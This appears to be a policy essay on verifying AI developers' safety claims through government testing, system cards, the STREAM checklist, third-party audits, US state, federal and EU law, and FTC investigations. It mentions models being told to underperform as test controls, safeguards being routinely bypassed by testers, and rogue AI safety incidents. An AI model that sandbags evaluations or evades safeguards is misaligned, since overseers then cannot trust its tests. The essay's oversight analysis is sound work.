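Secrecy also lets a developer benefit from a test whatever its result. A company can truthfully announce that the government examined its model before release. Customers may take this as approval, as they might with IBM's announcement about QBI, even if the examiners were alarmed. The Next Web argues that secrecy hurts companies too, because they cannot publicly evaluate or challenge a threshold they cannot see.

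Some invented numbers illustrate the loss. Suppose that one in five new models is dangerous at hacking. A severe test flags 90% of dangerous models, a lenient one flags only 10%, and both clear 95% of harmless models. If the public knows that a model passed the severe test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 2.6%. If it passed the lenient test, the chance falls only to about 19%.

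Suppose the public learns that the model passed, but considers the two tests equally likely to have been used. A dangerous model would pass half the time on average, so the chance that this one is dangerous falls to about 12%. Even if the testers did excellent work, the public can use only a small part of it. Under the present rules, the public doesn't learn that the model passed either.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. Nobody has reported this happening, but the example is a fair test of the rules because the government is withholding the records that would reveal it.

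### Publishing part of the test

The government could keep most of the benefit of secrecy, and avoid most of the harm, by hiding only the test tasks. It could still publish each test's protocol: the number of tasks, the version of the model the testers had, the tools and token budget they allowed, the scoring method, and the margin of error. CAISI published most of this for its Chinese assessments while keeping the PortBench tasks private.

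The order says that the agencies should share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd reads the text as letting the director of the NSA decide what is appropriate, though the sentence may give the director power only over which models are covered. Either way, officials could release more without a new order.

The protocol alone would not show how severe a test was. The most useful figure would be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, which testers could measure with positive controls. They could take models known to be good at hacking, tell some of them to underperform, mix them in with the others and count how many the test flagged. If it caught all 20, the true miss rate would probably be no more than 14%. In the invented example, publishing this figure would let the public distinguish the severe test from the lenient one while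 telling attackers almost nothing. The controls might be too easy, though, as UK AISI's may have been.

The government could also delay publication, for longer with tasks than with scores. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task a model can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so tasks at the limit of the best models would be fairly easy for their successors a year later. The government could then retire and publish most of them, withholding any that rely on unfixed weaknesses. Scores are useful for a much shorter time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a score published a year late would describe a model that few people still used. The government could instead publish scores on the day a model is released.

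Some of the material will have to stay secret permanently, so the public would need someone to examine it for them. Cleared outside experts could read the tasks, choose the positive controls themselves and report whether the test was sound. Like a panel on the cryptographic weaknesses, they would need a written right to publish a negative verdict. They should not come from companies on the list of trusted partners, since those companies could lose their early access over a bad review.

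These measures work best together. Publishing a protocol doesn't show that the testers followed it, so somebody independent needs to confirm that they did. A cleared panel is more likely to accept inadequate answers if it has no protocol to compare the work against.

### A standing public program

Budd's proposal is the easiest to carry out. It would let CAISI publish again and work with the NSA instead of competing with it. The NSA would keep the classified hacking tests, and CAISI would test whatever it could discuss openly. CAISI could then try to refute an American company's launch announcement by checking it as it checked Z.ai's.

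OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, has called for the center to have more money and support. More money would help a center that has $10 million a year, but the public would learn nothing from it if the results stayed inside the government. A developer may sincerely want a competent tester and may also prefer one friendly federal office to a dozen state regulators.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and write rules requiring disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. These measures are mainly checks on the government, but they would also affect testing, because a judge reviewing a restriction could ask for the evidence behind it, and the developer could then try to show that the test was flawed.

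A program built from scratch could take several forms, some much less useful for refuting developers' claims than others. A government-funded collection of shared benchmarks would mostly produce measurements rather than refutations. Free public testing tools would let many more people check developers' scores, though contamination would soon make any included tasks unreliable.

Prizes could fund research or help test developers' safety claims. A prize for the first model to do something difficult mainly pays for research, and winning it proves a capability. A bounty for the first person to get a forbidden answer out of a model is an attempt to refute a safety claim, and it recruits attackers whom the developer did not choose. Grants for better testing methods are also worthwhile, but they fund research and refute nothing until somebody uses the methods on a particular developer's claim.

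The approach closest to DARPA's quantum program would be to have each developer state a claim in advance and give a government team deep access to the model to look for a counterexample. This would also be the most expensive approach. At $200,000 per full-time position, a team the size of QBI's would cost $27.5 million a year, nearly three times CAISI's budget, excluding computing. A smaller program could test only one or two claims per model, perhaps the ones that most affect customers' safety.

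Deciding where to put such a program is harder than deciding how to run it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped instead for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, which it plainly needs.

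Both may be right, but a tester that depends on the White House for funding will find it hard to publish results the White House dislikes. Returning CAISI to the Commerce Department's sole control would not solve this, given what that department did to Astin. A legal duty to publish a summary of every test, in a fixed format and by a fixed date, whatever the result, would probably protect testers better than any position in the hierarchy. An official could then suppress a finding only by missing a public deadline.

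## Developers' safety reports and the audits meant to check them

Most government test results on new American models are not public, so the public relies largely on what developers report about themselves. The leading companies publish a safety report, often called a *system card*, with each major model. In it, the company usually argues that the model is below a *danger threshold*, a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Critics complain that companies rarely state what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

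### Arguing that a model is below a threshold

A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by showing that the model fails a test of some skill the ability requires. This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the skill is necessary and that the model didn't fail because of weak elicitation. If the model passes, it may still lack the ability, which may require other skills too. The developer would then need a different argument to support its conclusion.

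In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, which was one of its thresholds. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability, and Anthropic acknowledged that the tests could no longer rule it out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom believed that three months of improvements to the tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

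The argument depends on three steps, and a different result could have overturned each of them:

| Step | Result that would have overturned it |
|---|---|
| Staff can tell whether the model could do the job | The model does the job in a controlled trial after staff said it could not |
| None of the 16 thinks it could within three months | Several of them say yes and stand by their answer |
| Staff can foresee what better software would add | Someone builds the software in that time and the same model then does the job |

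Outsiders could not produce any of these results without Anthropic's help. Higher scores on the automated tests would not have mattered either, because Anthropic had already set those tests aside.

The opinions of 16 employees are weak evidence, because even if the 16 were a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to 17% of the staff disagreeing. Their estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Their jobs differ, but a range that wide suggests that they found the model's abilities hard to judge. They also worked for the company whose product they were judging. However, people who use a model every day may know of weaknesses that no benchmark measures, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that its tests had stopped working.

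### The 2025 criticism

Such admissions were less common a year earlier. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and complained that the companies published strong test results and then declared their models safe without connecting the two.

In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

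OpenAI may still have been right. A commenter on the post argued that existing tests are much easier than real work, which requires a model to keep track of a long project and learn as it goes. But if that was OpenAI's reason, it should have said so in the report and specified which harder test would show whether it was right.

The other example concerns elicitation. Meta concluded from its own tests that one of its models had no dangerous hacking ability. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that the model was not dangerous. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its testing could not support it, and the same method might have cleared a dangerous model.

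Stein-Perlman called the elicitation examples "cherry-picked" because the companies published too little for anyone to analyze their elicitation systematically. The examples show that published reports contained bad arguments, but not how common those arguments were.

Since then, companies have increasingly accepted that their best models may have dangerous abilities, and have based their case for safety on safeguards instead. A post from August 2025 was titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Claims about safeguards are easier for outsiders to check, because they can refute them by getting past the safeguards, as UK AISI has done with every system it has tried. It is hard to show that a model can help a novice build a weapon without running a long and dangerous experiment. Where companies still argue that a model lacks an ability, checking has become harder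 in one respect, because outsiders cannot rerun a survey of Anthropic's staff as they could at least try to rerun a benchmark.

### STREAM's question about falsification

*STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses the gap that Stein-Perlman complained about. It is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Researchers from groups including GovAI, METR and SecureBio wrote it in consultation with 23 experts, some from governments and AI companies. A report should state which threat each test is relevant to, give an example question, identify the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, describe how testers elicited the model's abilities, and compare the score with a human or other baseline.

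The last part of the checklist covers whether the report gives conditions that would falsify the developer's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions before the test. It also covers how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed in any notable way. By Stein-Perlman's account, the o3 report would fail the falsification item and an earlier one on what results would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

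Registration matters because a developer usually runs several tests. If it chooses afterwards which one counts, it can cite a low score from any of them, even if the model is dangerous.

A written condition would also expose changes of position. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, could no longer rule out danger because models scored too well on it. According to Stein-Perlman, the company's report on the Claude 4 models did not mention this and said only that the models were below the threshold.

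The standard includes a rubric for scoring published reports, but its graded example is a stylized report, so it doesn't show how any real company would score. A good score would also say little about the quality of the test, because the rubric covers only the reporting. A developer could register a condition that almost no dangerous model would meet and still get credit for registering it. When details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement could at least confirm that the missing details exist and match the summary, but somebody has to look inside the company to find out whether the developer ran the tests properly.

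### What an auditor would see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI and several dozen other contributors, proposes that auditors verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. Auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal covers misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm inside it before any customer has access.

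Depending on the audit, auditors could see the model's internals, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and records of who made safety decisions and why. They could also interview staff. With Opus 4.6, they could have questioned the 16 staff members, surveyed others, and watched the model attempt a junior researcher's work. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company had selected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

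The proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels*, which tell readers how much an audit can establish:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives them more access to private information, so they depend less on the company's word and can assess risks across the company. The most advanced developers should aim for this soon.
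- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

The low levels are therefore better at refuting claims than at confirming them. An AAL-1 auditor who finds that a safeguard was switched off has refuted the claim that it was always on. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the company may have withheld the relevant records.

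Most auditors depend on the companies they audit for their income, which gives them a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditing firm. It also recommends a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It is less definite about how else auditors could be paid, but says that alternatives "should also be urgently explored".

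One alternative has done well in a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the experiment assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and randomly checked their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much was due to the fund. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, though random assignment would work only if there were enough competent auditors.

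### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors on much looser terms. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says each company should have four layers: internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

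On December 3, the companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. They will have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold the board committees' first compliance reviews by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

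Because of the order of the deadlines, the auditors may arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Each company would also be audited against its own standards. An auditor could refute a company's claim that it follows them, but a company with weak standards would pass more easily than one with strict standards.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped design. An auditor might also agree to a narrow scope, and customers might take a favorable report on a few safeguards as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real, because a company could keep its promise by hiring a sympathetic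 consultant on December 31.

### What the law lets outsiders refute

State and European laws go further than the accord, and three federal proposals would go further still. They differ in who does the checking and in which claims a check could refute:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | What a check could refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | State attorney general | Statements about catastrophic risk or about following the company's own framework |
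| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | State officials | A framework's promises, when an incident contradicts them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Independent auditors | The company's account of its own practices |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | AI Office or experts it appoints | Claims about the model itself |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors the companies hire | The claim that internal controls work |
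| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent verification organizations | The company's account of its risks and safeguards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The same kind of organizations, with government approval | The claim that a model is fit for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The claim that a model meets government standards |

SB 53 bars frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company writes that nobody can get weapons advice from its model and a tester later gets some, the tester has refuted the claim, but the company may not have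 broken the law. The FTC's rule that advertisers must have evidence before making a claim is stricter, because good faith is no excuse.

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, and the law gives outside testers no access to models or records. It does protect employees who report serious dangers, and this protection may be its most useful feature for refuting developers' claims, because an employee who has seen internal test results can know that a statement is false when no outsider could.

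Incidents can also refute a safety claim, without anyone designing a test. California requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company still has to notice the incident and recognize it as critical, so these rules work best when the harm is obvious.

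Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor who can see internal records could find that a company isn't following its framework, which outsiders in California can learn only from an employee or a lawsuit. But a yearly audit is slow for this industry. OpenAI released three major models between July and November 2026, so a finding about one could be out of date before the next audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and recommends that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

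The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest testing power now in force. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the company complies with the Act when its documents are not enough. The office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through the company's programming interface or by other means, including source code. Since August 2026, a company that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can decline the voluntary testing by US agencies, but they cannot lawfully refuse the AI Office access. The office must protect trade secrets, though, so the public might learn little about how it tested a model.

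In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the proposals in Congress. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any deployment, even an internal one, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim could sue over the harm without having to show that the company had said anything false. Hashim and colleagues say the act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

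Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would have to make its case first, and it might not win approval just because no one had refuted its claim. Under SB 53, by contrast, a model stays on the market while the state tries to show that a statement about it was false. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers would have fewer requirements to hold a company to. All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

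The companies' positions on these bills differ. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed required outside reviews in September, before the revision. The original FRONTIER Act would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Accepting outside reviews in exchange for uniform rules would be attractive to a large developer. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might make it even harder legally to block a dangerous model.

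### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can use existing law to obtain the evidence behind a company's claims. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026) broke the news in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Axios' source as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

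The inquiry could test safety claims because the commission can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards in marketing materials with what its incident records show it knew at the time. An outside jailbreaker can show that a safeguard failed on one day, but not that the company already knew it was failing.

The commission had not accused either company of deceiving anyone. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The inquiry concerns consumer protection, so it is better suited to testing a promise to customers than a technical judgment that a model is below a biological threshold. If it ends in a settlement, as the IntelliVision case did, the FTC will not have to prove its allegations, and the public may see only a summary of the evidence.

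### Cost, secrecy and competence

Developers' first objection to mandatory audits is cost, which is a serious problem for small companies. Desai, who sells such assessments, warns that an expensive process could shut them out. But the heaviest duties in the state laws fall on large companies. New York's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. A $5 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 1% of its revenue, and for the largest developers the expense would be negligible. They may care more about delay, since holding up a release by a month could cost far more than the auditor's fee. But auditors can do much of their work between releases by reviewing security and decision-making.

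The better objection is that auditors who learn how a model works, or how its safeguards fail, could leak that knowledge or have it stolen. *Frontier AI Auditing* replies that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. The most sensitive records could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read them under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive for auditors to read, though they would then have to trust the summary. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and in some cases regulators would get the full one. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a developer can fairly ask that auditors meet the same security standards as its own staff.

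Developers can also doubt whether auditors will be competent. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that firms work together to cover the gaps, and that accreditation have separate tiers and specialties. An auditor's mistakes can hurt a developer, as nearly happened when Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested GLM-5.3 with the wrong settings. A developer can fix such mistakes if it is allowed to correct factual errors before publication. But it has no reason to complain when an auditor misses a real danger, so regulators most need to look for that kind of mistake, perhaps by having a second team repeat some audits without seeing the first team's report.
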